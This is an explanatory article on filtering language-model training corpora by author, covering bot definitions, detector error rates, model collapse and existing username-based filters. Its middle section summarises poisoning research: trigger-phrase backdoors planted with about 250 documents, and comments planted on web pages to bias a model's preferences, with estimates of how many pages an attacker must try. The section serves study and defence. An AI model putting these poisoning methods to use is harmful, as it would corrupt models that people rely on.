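# Filtering Training Corpora by Author Authenticity and the Reliability of Bot Detection

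## What does it mean to filter a training corpus by author?

In the first stage of training a language model, developers train it to predict the next word across trillions of words of existing text, called the pretraining corpus. Later stages tune the model for conversation or particular tasks and need far less text. Most of a pretraining corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can post under any name and some text comes from software or from people pretending to be someone else.

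An author filter is a rule or model that keeps or drops text based on a judgement about who or what wrote it. A few corpora have already been filtered this way in some form. The case for wider use depends largely on bot detectors, which researchers and platforms developed to find automated accounts on social media, and on how often those detectors are wrong.

### From web page to training text

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how the developers cleaned their training corpus. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of the corpus's 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Academic PDFs and computer code make up most of the rest. The developers extracted the readable text from 252.6 billion web documents. They removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist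 of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive, and pages with common spam phrases. They then used a small classifier to predict the language of each remaining page and kept the English ones, which left 38.8 billion documents.

Next, the developers removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. They also removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and long passages that recurred across the collection. This left 9.7 billion documents. Two more classifiers sorted these by topic and scored them for quality, so that the final mix could draw more heavily on the better pages.

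Other pipelines use much the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) filtered by language first, removed exact duplicates second and applied the blocklist last, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 39.1 billion. Each step is a rough statistical guess with a cut-off that somebody chose. CuraWeb keeps a page if the language classifier is more than 50% confident that it is in English. FineWeb, another large web corpus, sets the cut-off at 65%, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass it.

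None of these steps uses information about who wrote a page, but some of them still remove bot posts. Deduplication keeps only one copy of a message that a thousand accounts have pasted, and the spam rules catch crude advertising. But the quality classifier may well give fluent machine prose a high score, since for Olmo 3 its examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum and logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

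Where an author filter belongs in this sequence depends on whether it checks accounts or only wording. A filter that checks accounts has to run near the start, because text extraction usually discards the username, the date and the link to a profile. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), four well-known web pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) do not extract page metadata such as the publication date. The most similar existing filter is the blocklist of web addresses, which also rejects text based on its source. A filter that checks only wording can run at any point after extraction, most naturally alongside the quality classifier.

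### Automated, deceptive or machine-written

People use the word "bot" for several different things. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, noted that the field had no agreed definition, with computer scientists tending to define bots by their automation and social scientists by their social or political effects. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected definitions from research and industry, found that many included malice, and proposed a neutral one that starts from automation and treats good or bad use separately.

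In that neutral sense, a bot is an account that uses software to produce or publish its posts. It may be openly labelled and harmless. A social bot is a bot that poses as an ordinary person. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, whether software or a person operates it. AI-written text is text that a language model wrote, regardless of who posted it. An author filter could target automation, deception or AI-written text, and these overlap only in part.

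| Account | Automated? | Deceptive? | Did a language model write the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled weather bot | Yes | No | No |
| Paid human troll | No | Yes | No |
| Sincere person posting AI-polished text | No | No | In part |
| AI-run account posing as a voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The programmer jordanreger published *nwsbots*, a simple program that takes tornado, thunderstorm and flash-flood warnings from the US National Weather Service's data feed and posts them to the social network Bluesky. Rules against automation can accidentally affect such accounts. When Twitter limited automated posting in 2023, Weather Service offices warned that some of their alerts might no longer appear, as CBS reported in *Will the National Weather Service lose the ability to auto-publish some tweets?* (2023). *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a paper on finding state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, points out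 that a detector of automation would also flag the moderation bots that many Reddit communities run. A corpus builder might still drop weather alerts for being repetitive, but that would be filtering by quality, which existing filters can already do.

Trolls are the opposite case. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of bloggers paid to post pro-Russian material under invented profiles. Journalists often called these accounts "Russian bots", though people typed the posts. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer the word "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person controls manually. They also describe "clickworkers", poorly paid people who spread political messages and like or share posts on request. Clickworkers behave enough like ordinary users to get past spam filters and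 bot detectors. A filter that removed every automated post and nothing else would keep everything both groups wrote.

Sincere writers who use AI help are probably the largest of the four groups. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations with the chatbot. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users wanted the program to modify, edit or translate their own text, according to a United Nations University summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. How much of such text a language model wrote is a matter of degree, which Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measure with an edit ratio in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. The ratio is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited version, divided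 by the length of the longer text. Untouched human writing scores 0, and they assign 1 to text that a model generated without a human draft. A corrected comma scores near 0 and a complete rewrite near 1, so a filter needs a cutoff somewhere on this scale.

Just before the US midterm elections, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) reported an example of the false voter. Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, had found accounts with likely links to China that posed as American voters and posted divisive political content. The finding concerns who the accounts pretended to be and leaves open whether people or software wrote the posts. Investigators can often establish this kind of deception without learning how the posts were written.

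Laws and platform rules differ on which of these things matters. The California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) defines a bot by automation alone and separately bans using bots to deceive people about a sale or an election, so a bot that discloses what it is remains lawful. The later bill *AB 410* (2025), which stalled in committee, would have defined a bot as an automated account that a reasonable person could take for a human and whose posts are not produced by a human or are produced by generative AI. A weather bot that nobody could mistake for a person would no longer have counted as a bot. Meta's policy *Inauthentic Behavior* defines the offence by deception about identity or origin, whether or not the account is automated.

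Many accounts don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Researchers call an account a "cyborg" when a person and a program share it, but Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. They ask whether the term covers a person who schedules posts with a standard tool, or a news organisation whose account posts automatically with occasional human checks. In the 2017 British election, some people volunteered their own profiles for automated campaigning, so software posted from accounts that belonged to real people with genuine opinions.

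### Judging accounts and judging text

Account-level detection judges an account from its profile, activity, contacts and posts taken together. According to Cresci, Botometer, a tool that many academic studies have relied on, used more than 1,200 features of an account, including the timing of its actions and the structure of its network. Platforms have better evidence, including IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints, which Gorwa and Guilbeault list among the data that outside researchers cannot get. A corpus builder working from a web archive has less than those researchers, only a page of text, its address and perhaps a username. To use account-level detection, the builder has to collect the account data separately, before the account disappears.

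Even full account data describe an account only at the time they were collected. One account that Graphika flagged had more than 200,000 followers and was presented as a blog on Philippine culture, but it had begun to post pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it or otherwise lost control of it. If the account did change hands, a filter that removes all its posts also removes whatever the earlier owner wrote in good faith.

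AI-text detectors appeal to corpus builders because they need only the wording of a text to judge whether a language model wrote it. Shan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 14 features of each text, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length. It separated fully generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most of their conditions, though with only about 79% for one of the eight models they tried. On these features, edited text looked much more like human writing than like generated writing, so a detector trained on wholly generated text may miss it. Some detectors make the opposite error. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors and found that they frequently flagged human text after even minimal polishing. *MixDetect* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of conventional detectors, which classify text as either human or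 AI and cannot measure how much it has been edited.

Wording also carries little information about deception. The paid troll's posts are human writing, and an AI-text detector that worked perfectly would pass them.

### Counting the errors

Most detectors give each account a bot score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more humans. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector flags 90 of the bots and 90 of the humans.

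| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of bots in the population before any filtering, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of humans that it wrongly flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 90 out of 180, or 50%. The detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, so it could fairly be advertised as 90% accurate, even though half of the accounts it flags belong to people. The same measures apply to texts, with machine-written texts in place of bots.

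Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1% of the accounts were bots, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%. Ng and Carley analyzed data on some 200 million Twitter users across seven events and estimated that about 20% were bots on average, and 43% around the 2020 US election. At those base rates, precision would be about 69% and 87%. But their estimates also come from a detector, and a detector's mistakes inflate or shrink its counts. The detector in the table, for example, flags 18% of a population in which 10% are bots.

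All of this assumes that somebody knows the truth about each account and that "bot" is the right category to target. Flagging the weather bot is correct if the aim is to remove automation, but a filter meant to remove deception should keep the weather bot and remove the troll.

Whether the results in the table are acceptable to a corpus builder depends partly on which people the filter removes. Filtering leaves 820 accounts, only 10 of them bots, so the share of bots falls from 10% to about 1%. It also removes 90 people, a tenth of the human authors, which may seem a small loss in a process that already discards some 96% of the raw documents. If those 90 are a random sample of the humans, the corpus shrinks a little and the mix of voices stays the same, but if they all belong to one community of 180 people, that community loses half its members from the corpus.

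In real use, a bot detector's errors cluster in particular groups of accounts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that Botometer misclassified 10.5% of a set of NASA-related accounts and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, although its benchmark scores suggested far better performance. The reliability of an author filter therefore depends on which errors it makes and which authors they affect.

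## What do inauthentic authors do to a language model?

Removing some real people's writing from a corpus is justified only if the inauthentic accounts removed with it would have harmed the model. Someone could use such accounts to plant a claim or to make an opinion look more common than it is. If a language model writes their posts, later models train on its output and may gradually lose whatever is rare in human writing. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others, and some would occur whoever wrote the text.

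### Planted claims

Deliberately adding harmful text to training data is called poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in with clean ones. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

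The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large corpora safer than small ones. One patient person could write 250 documents without using bots.

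However, producing gibberish after a trigger is very different from a changed belief. The effect can also fade. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

An attacker also has to get the text into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments that outsiders leave on web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

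P(included) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives curation) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 Common Crawl pages, 3.4% of which carried comments. For the second, the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages with short texts of their own and ran a standard text extractor, which kept 71.9% of the planted texts. They posted nothing on live sites. For the third, they applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, the corpus of the Olmo 3 models. The rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall. With the original comments, 7.2% of pages passed, so the planted text made little difference to whether a page got through.

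The result, about 0.13%, is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. It also assumes an attacker who tries every page. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The attacker would need automation to try that many, and an author filter that caught only some of the bots would raise the number further.

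But the number 250 may not apply to comments. The poisoned documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared on other people's pages. The inclusion estimate rests on a single curation pipeline. Commercial crawlers may also behave differently from Common Crawl, and some sites with comment sections have bot protections that a stored page doesn't show.

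To test whether such comments affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with a little planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted name than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models, trained without the planted text, scored close to 50%. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens. It gives results before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

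| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left a clear preference at every size, and tuning on clean conversations removed most of it in the two largest models. That is reassuring, but 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the test on a model as large as those people use. Even at a hundredth of the original amount, or 0.001% of tokens, the planted text shifted the 1.3B model by 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after tuning. With 20 test items for each pair of rivals, shifts of two or three points may be mostly noise.

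At that lowest dose, the shift after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points at 65M parameters to 11.2 at 1.3B. The larger model trained on 20 times as much text, so the same percentage meant 20 times as many planted tokens. This fits Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

### How common an opinion looks

A thousand fake accounts can distort a corpus without posting anything false, by making ordinary opinions seem more widely held than they are. Whether this affects a model depends on how closely its output follows the frequencies in its corpus.

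The connection is strong for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones, and that this pattern appears early in training. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) found a similar pattern for popularity in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two Olmo models, then asked the models which of two names was more popular. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts, where 1 would mean the same order. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts, so exposure and real popularity are hard to tell apart for most names. Among the least-mentioned names, these correlations fell to 0.31 and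 0.10 respectively, which suggests that a model's judgement of obscure subjects follows the corpus more than public interest.

Language models tend to give common words more often than rare ones, but their favourite answer is often not the most common word. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared single-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. Of the words the models gave, the one most common in ordinary use was their favourite in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 answers to a request for a vegetable. By analogy, a flood of posts might add an opinion to those a model expresses without making it the usual answer.

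*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political stances in training documents with those of the models trained on them. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of the documents by their stance on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, and put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models. The balance of stances in the documents correlated with the models' own at 0.88 on average, and in most cases the two already matched before any tuning. However, each correlation rests on just eight issues, and the one for the Pythia model was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora also resembled each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had not been trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues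 state that their result doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

Work on state media comes closer to showing cause. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Waight and colleagues (2026) continued a model's pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that it became more favourable to the Chinese government. Li and colleagues also measured how much of the text in the FineWeb corpora comes from state-owned or state-funded outlets, some of which are editorially independent. The share was 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but it was far higher in languages with little text online, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

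They also found that among English state media pages, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise came mainly because independent publishers began to block web crawlers. A filter that wrongly removes people could likewise leave another group of authors dominant.

At least one developer already acts on this concern. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes special filtering of Russian text on the grounds that state censorship suppresses dissent on certain topics, which makes people seem to agree more in crawled text than they do. A bot detector would not solve this problem, because state outlets publish under their own names and the text that censorship leaves behind may come entirely from real people.

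None of these experiments added posts from fake accounts and measured the effect on the opinions a model expresses, so the harm from social bots remains an inference. It is a plausible one, especially for minor topics and small languages, where a few authors supply much of the text.

### Training on model output

Concern that machine-written text damages later models dates to 2023, when researchers introduced the term "model collapse". According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), the original result concerned repeated training on synthetic data alone, with each model learning only from the previous model's output. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 10,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case a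 successor trained only on those documents could not learn it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models remain fluent after such losses, which makes the losses hard to notice.

Real corpora don't work like this, because old human text remains available when new machine text arrives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that when real and synthetic data accumulate, the error levels off instead of growing. The simplest case is estimating an average. Let v be the variance (the expected squared error) of the first estimate, and let each generation produce a new batch of data around the latest estimate. If the next generation uses only the newest batch, every round adds another v, and after k rounds the variance is k × v. If it uses everything so far, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data and its error shrinks accordingly:

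variance after k rounds = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The estimate becomes somewhat worse than one made from the real data alone, but it never collapses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that the problem persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. The two results are compatible because a mixture can be worse than the same quantity of real data without getting worse indefinitely. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that under accumulation the error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that fresh real data prevents collapse if it gets enough weight in training. *Reviewing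 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small synthetic proportion can start the process, but it also treats a sufficient supply of real data as critical.

Myakala and colleagues argue that accumulation helps only those who can tell real text from synthetic. The procedure in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway* does not require this, since each model trains on all the data, unsorted. It does require keeping the human text, and an author filter with many false positives removes some of it.

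### The case for leaving machine text and junk in

Many developers now add machine-written text on purpose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had language models rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each result, mixed half and half with original web text. Models trained on pages rewritten as maths problems scored 15.31 on their combined benchmarks and those trained on tables scored 14.83, compared with 13.77 for the web corpus DCLM. Some other styles of rewriting scored below DCLM. The team later released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text.

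So machine authorship can't be harmful in itself. These developers chose the source pages, the instructions and the proportion of original text. A corpus builder controls none of these when machine text comes from unknown accounts. Rewriting doesn't clean up the source pages either. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase pages with planted claims, about two-thirds of the claims survived in the model's wording.

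In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) raised a broader objection, asking whether web text needs filtering at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often repeating the same text many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They mainly measured how well a model predicted text from three other collections.

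Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text than on text from any of the five filters, provided they trained for long enough. Deliberately including documents of random letters did large models almost no lasting harm, and including real documents with their words shuffled improved them. One explanation is that a large enough model can handle junk separately from good text, while a small one lacks the spare capacity to do so.

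Mohri and colleagues project that for all of Common Crawl, some 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would give better results than using one common filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training run. With less compute, filtering would still help. The projection extrapolates from samples thousands of times smaller than the full crawl. The crawl dates from before 2023 and so contains little AI text, and the experiments leave out instruction tuning.

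A further limit matters more for inauthentic authors. Random letters look nothing like ordinary prose, but a competent false claim does, and Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn a wrong capital of France if enough documents state it. They offer a simple theory of when a filter helps. Let p be the share of relevant examples that give the right answer, and let r be the fraction of wrong examples the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right examples it keeps. Then

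share of right answers after filtering = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose half the examples are correct, and the filter keeps 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of correct examples rises from 50% to 90%. If 95% were correct to begin with, the same filter raises the share only to 99.4%. But if the filter tends to remove the people who know the answer, so that it keeps 40% of the correct examples and 60% of the wrong ones, the share falls from 50% to 40%.

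In a small check of Common Crawl on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But few people have a motive to lie about these subjects, and the ratio may be much worse for the subjects that influence campaigns target.

### Which harms depend on the author?

A planted claim does the same damage whether a bot or a sincere believer posted it, because the model trains on the same words. Information about the author can still help identify planted claims, since a campaign across thousands of pages may leave a pattern that no single comment reveals. But fact-checking could catch some of these claims without judging whether the accounts are authentic, and Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

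Model collapse depends on whether a model wrote the text and how much human writing remains alongside it, regardless of the author's honesty. An AI-written summary contributes to collapse even if it is openly labelled, whereas a paid troll's posts don't if the troll typed them all.

With opinions, however, a thousand posts in favour of a tax cut are fair evidence of support if a thousand people wrote them, but misleading if one office did, even when the wording is identical. Only information about the authors can separate the two cases. This is the best reason to filter by author, but it is also the harm with the least direct evidence. False positives are also more serious here, because a filter that wrongly removes half of a community makes that community's opinions look rarer than they are.

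## Which training corpora have removed bot-written text, and how?

A few developers have filtered their training data by author, almost always by checking usernames. They did this with conversations from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, and from the discussion site Reddit, because both are available as archives that include the username with every comment. The developers mainly wanted to remove automatic notices and other clutter, so their filters target automation rather than deception.

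### GitHub conversations

The best-documented example is the training data for StarCoder, an open model that writes code. Besides code, the data included some 30.9 million GitHub conversations, which made up about 7% of it by volume (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023, *StarCoder*). The conversations came from issues, where users report bugs or suggest changes, and pull requests, where someone proposes new code for a project.

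After dropping very short issues, they deleted every comment whose author's username matched one of three lists. The first contained 15 complete usernames, such as "coveralls" and "codecov-io". The second contained seven keywords that could appear anywhere in a name, including "[bot]", "jenkins" and "travis" (Jenkins and Travis CI are programs that build and test code). The third contained endings such as "-ci", "-linter" and "bot". This step removed 17% of all events (comments and actions such as closing an issue) and left 14.7% of the issues empty.

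The developers added another rule, partly to catch bots that the lists had missed. They dropped any single-user conversation if its text reached 7,000 characters or it had more than ten events. This removed another 14% of issues, probably including some written by people, such as a programmer's long record of investigating a bug in a thread that nobody else joined. Because the developers had already removed the bot comments, a conversation between one person and a bot also counted as having a single user.

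Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same username step for the next model, StarCoder 2, but it removed only 3% of issues. They contrast this with the earlier 17%, which was a share of events. The 14.7% of issues that StarCoder's filter emptied is a closer comparison, though still much higher than 3%. They attribute the difference mainly to pull requests, which were mixed with issues in the first data set and handled separately in the second.

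That explanation is plausible, because bots do much of the routine work on pull requests. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020) re-examined 188,000 pull requests that they had studied earlier without separating out the bots. Bots had written 20% of the comments and accepted or rejected 25% of the pull requests.

Lozhkov and colleagues dropped pull requests that a bot had opened or that only bots had commented on, and they deleted bot comments from the rest. They also dropped pull requests whose titles contained words such as "dependency" or "release", which removes routine update notices regardless of who wrote them. They give no separate figure for the bot rules for pull requests, so the 3% understates how much bot-written text they removed in total.

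### Reddit comments

BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020, learned to converse from 1.5 billion Reddit comments. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) lists nine reasons for dropping a comment, including that its author is a known bot, that it contains a link, or that it is too long. When the researchers dropped a comment, they also dropped every reply below it. The model was learning to write each comment from the thread above it, so a reply without its context would have been less useful. The bot rule therefore also removed people's replies to bots. The description of the rule doesn't include the list of bots or the share of comments removed.

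The first version of Dolma, the corpus behind the early Olmo models, included 80 billion tokens from Reddit. Its developers started with 378 million posts and removed comments shorter than 500 characters, opening posts shorter than 400, and anything over 40,000. They kept a comment only if it had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. They also discarded posts that their authors had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of adult material.

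None of these rules filters by author, even though the source data, the Pushshift Reddit archive, includes usernames. The length and vote rules probably removed many automatic notices, since these are often short and get few upvotes. But the same rules would keep a long comment from a popular bot and remove a person's unpopular opinion.

### Names, lists and set phrases

Academic researchers who study Reddit have tried more ways to find bots. The simplest is to search usernames for the word "bot". *MTNT* (2018), a collection of informal text for testing translation software, dropped comments from any username that contained "bot" or "AutoModerator", the name of Reddit's automatic moderation account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a narrower rule that removes names ending in "bot", "gpt" or "mods", along with a hand-made list of bots. *Understanding Users'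 Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) also reports filtering by known bots and username patterns.

Accounts with "bot" in their names usually have owners who are open about the automation. Username rules therefore work fairly well on GitHub, where Golzadeh and colleagues found no evidence of deliberately malicious bots. They are nearly useless against social bots that pose as voters and against paid trolls, because whoever runs these accounts has every reason to choose ordinary names. But they do remove harmless bots that are openly named, such as weather bots.

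The same rules also remove text written by people. A search for "bot" anywhere in a name matches the surnames Abbott and Botha, and any username containing "robotics". StarCoder's rule matches "bot" only at the end of a name, so it keeps Abbott but removes Talbot and Cabot. Its keywords "travis" and "jenkins", both common personal names, match anywhere in a name. When a person's name matches, the filter removes all of their comments from the data. Counting the people in a random sample of matched names would be easy, but no such check appears in the descriptions of these filters.

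Lists of known bots avoid accidental matches if compiled carefully. Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021), in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, used a list based on a Reddit custom. Users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an account they think is automated, and a website counts these replies. The researchers excluded the 263 accounts with more than 300 such replies. Someone may call a person a bad bot as an insult, but few people will attract 300 of these replies. The high threshold misses less prominent bots. The researchers found two more by hand, "darkrepostbot" and "tweettranscriberbot", which a simple username rule would have caught. A bot that passes as human may never receive such a reply.

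Another approach is to look for phrases that bots use to identify themselves. The list in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) includes "I am a bot", "This action was performed automatically" and the signature of a bot that finds accidental haikus. These phrases also occur in human comments, such as "You think I'm a bot?" A false match on a phrase does less harm than one on a username, because it removes only a single comment.

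Posting behaviour can also help identify bots. *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) describes removing accounts that had posted exactly the same comment more than 100 times, accounts on an unofficial bot list and deleted accounts. Together these had written about 4.5 million comments, roughly 8% of the original data. The researchers then excluded every session of more than ten comments, partly to catch further bots. This removed another 7.25 million comments, some of which must have been written by people.

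All these methods depend on bots being easy to spot. Duddu, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Secondhand Stress*, added a check on writing style to their study of two Reddit communities for graduate-school applicants. From 1,587,512 posts and comments, they first removed 3,623 (0.23%) using known bots and self-identifying phrases. They then used a classifier to estimate the probability that each text was written in the style of an AI agent, and removed everything that scored 0.75 or more, which was another 5,788 records (0.36%).

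The style classifier thus removed 1.6 times as many records as the older rules, and those rules had let all of them through. Some may be by disguised bots, but others may be by applicants who write formally or polished their posts with a chatbot. Duddu and colleagues report no error rate for this step, so the extra removals don't show that the filter became more accurate.

The table compares the shares that the different filters removed.

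| Data | Rule | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues and pull requests (StarCoder) | Username lists | 17% of events; 14.7% of issues left empty |
| GitHub issues only (StarCoder 2) | Same username lists | 3% of issues |
| Reddit comments, 2016 study | Bot list, repeated comments and deleted accounts | About 8% of comments |
| Reddit admissions communities, 2026 study | Known bots and bot phrases | 0.23% of posts and comments |
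| Reddit admissions communities, 2026 study | AI-agent style | 0.36% of posts and comments |

These figures don't measure how common bots are. A low figure may mean that a site has few bots or that the rule misses most of them, and the 8% includes people who had deleted their accounts.

### Classifiers for GitHub accounts

Researchers studying GitHub have also trained classifiers to find bots whose names don't identify them as bots. To get reliable examples, Golzadeh and colleagues showed the comments of 5,082 accounts to at least two raters each, with the account names hidden. A third rater looked at difficult cases, and the group discussed disagreements. They identified 4,473 humans and 527 bots. They left out four accounts they couldn't agree on and 78 mixed accounts, whose owners used automatic tools to write some of their comments. Mixed accounts are probably more common now that programmers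 let AI agents write comments and pull requests for them.

The classifier relies mainly on repetition. It groups an account's similar comments into patterns, then uses the number of comments, the number of patterns, and how unevenly the comments are spread across the patterns. A bot's 100 test reports may follow only two or three templates, while a person who writes 100 comments usually words most of them differently.

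The BoDeGHa tool had precision, recall and F1 (a single score that combines the first two) of 0.98 on the 40% of accounts the researchers set aside for testing. *BotHawk* (2023) cites the same F1 score for BoDeGHa and 92.4% for a rival tool, BotHunter.

These scores are better than they would be for bots alone, because the 0.98 is an average weighted by the number of accounts of each kind, and only about 211 of the 2,000 test accounts were bots. A weighted recall of 0.98 means that the classifier got about 40 accounts wrong. Its precision on bots would be 84% if all 40 were people it had flagged, and its recall on bots would be 81% if all 40 were bots it had missed.

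The researchers also deliberately included 438 likely bot accounts, 386 of them because their names contained strings such as "bot", "ci" or "auto". Bots are therefore probably rarer among ordinary GitHub users than in this sample, where they made up 10.5% of accounts, and the same classifier would have lower precision where bots are rarer.

The method also works only on accounts with at least ten comments. Only 79,342 of the more than 800,000 commenters in the original data had written that many, and they wrote 58% of the comments. A corpus builder would need another rule for the remaining 42%, which came from the least active commenters.

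The method also worked less well on a different kind of text from the same site. *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages* (2021) tested it on commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to changes in their code. Even after the researchers retrained it on 6,922 contributors, its precision was only 0.80. They concluded that commit messages alone were not enough to match the earlier results.

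StarCoder 2's developers used only username lists to identify bots, although BoDeGHa had been available as open-source software well before then. Lists take little compute to run on millions of conversations, and they work on an account with a single comment.

### Why most corpora cannot check the author

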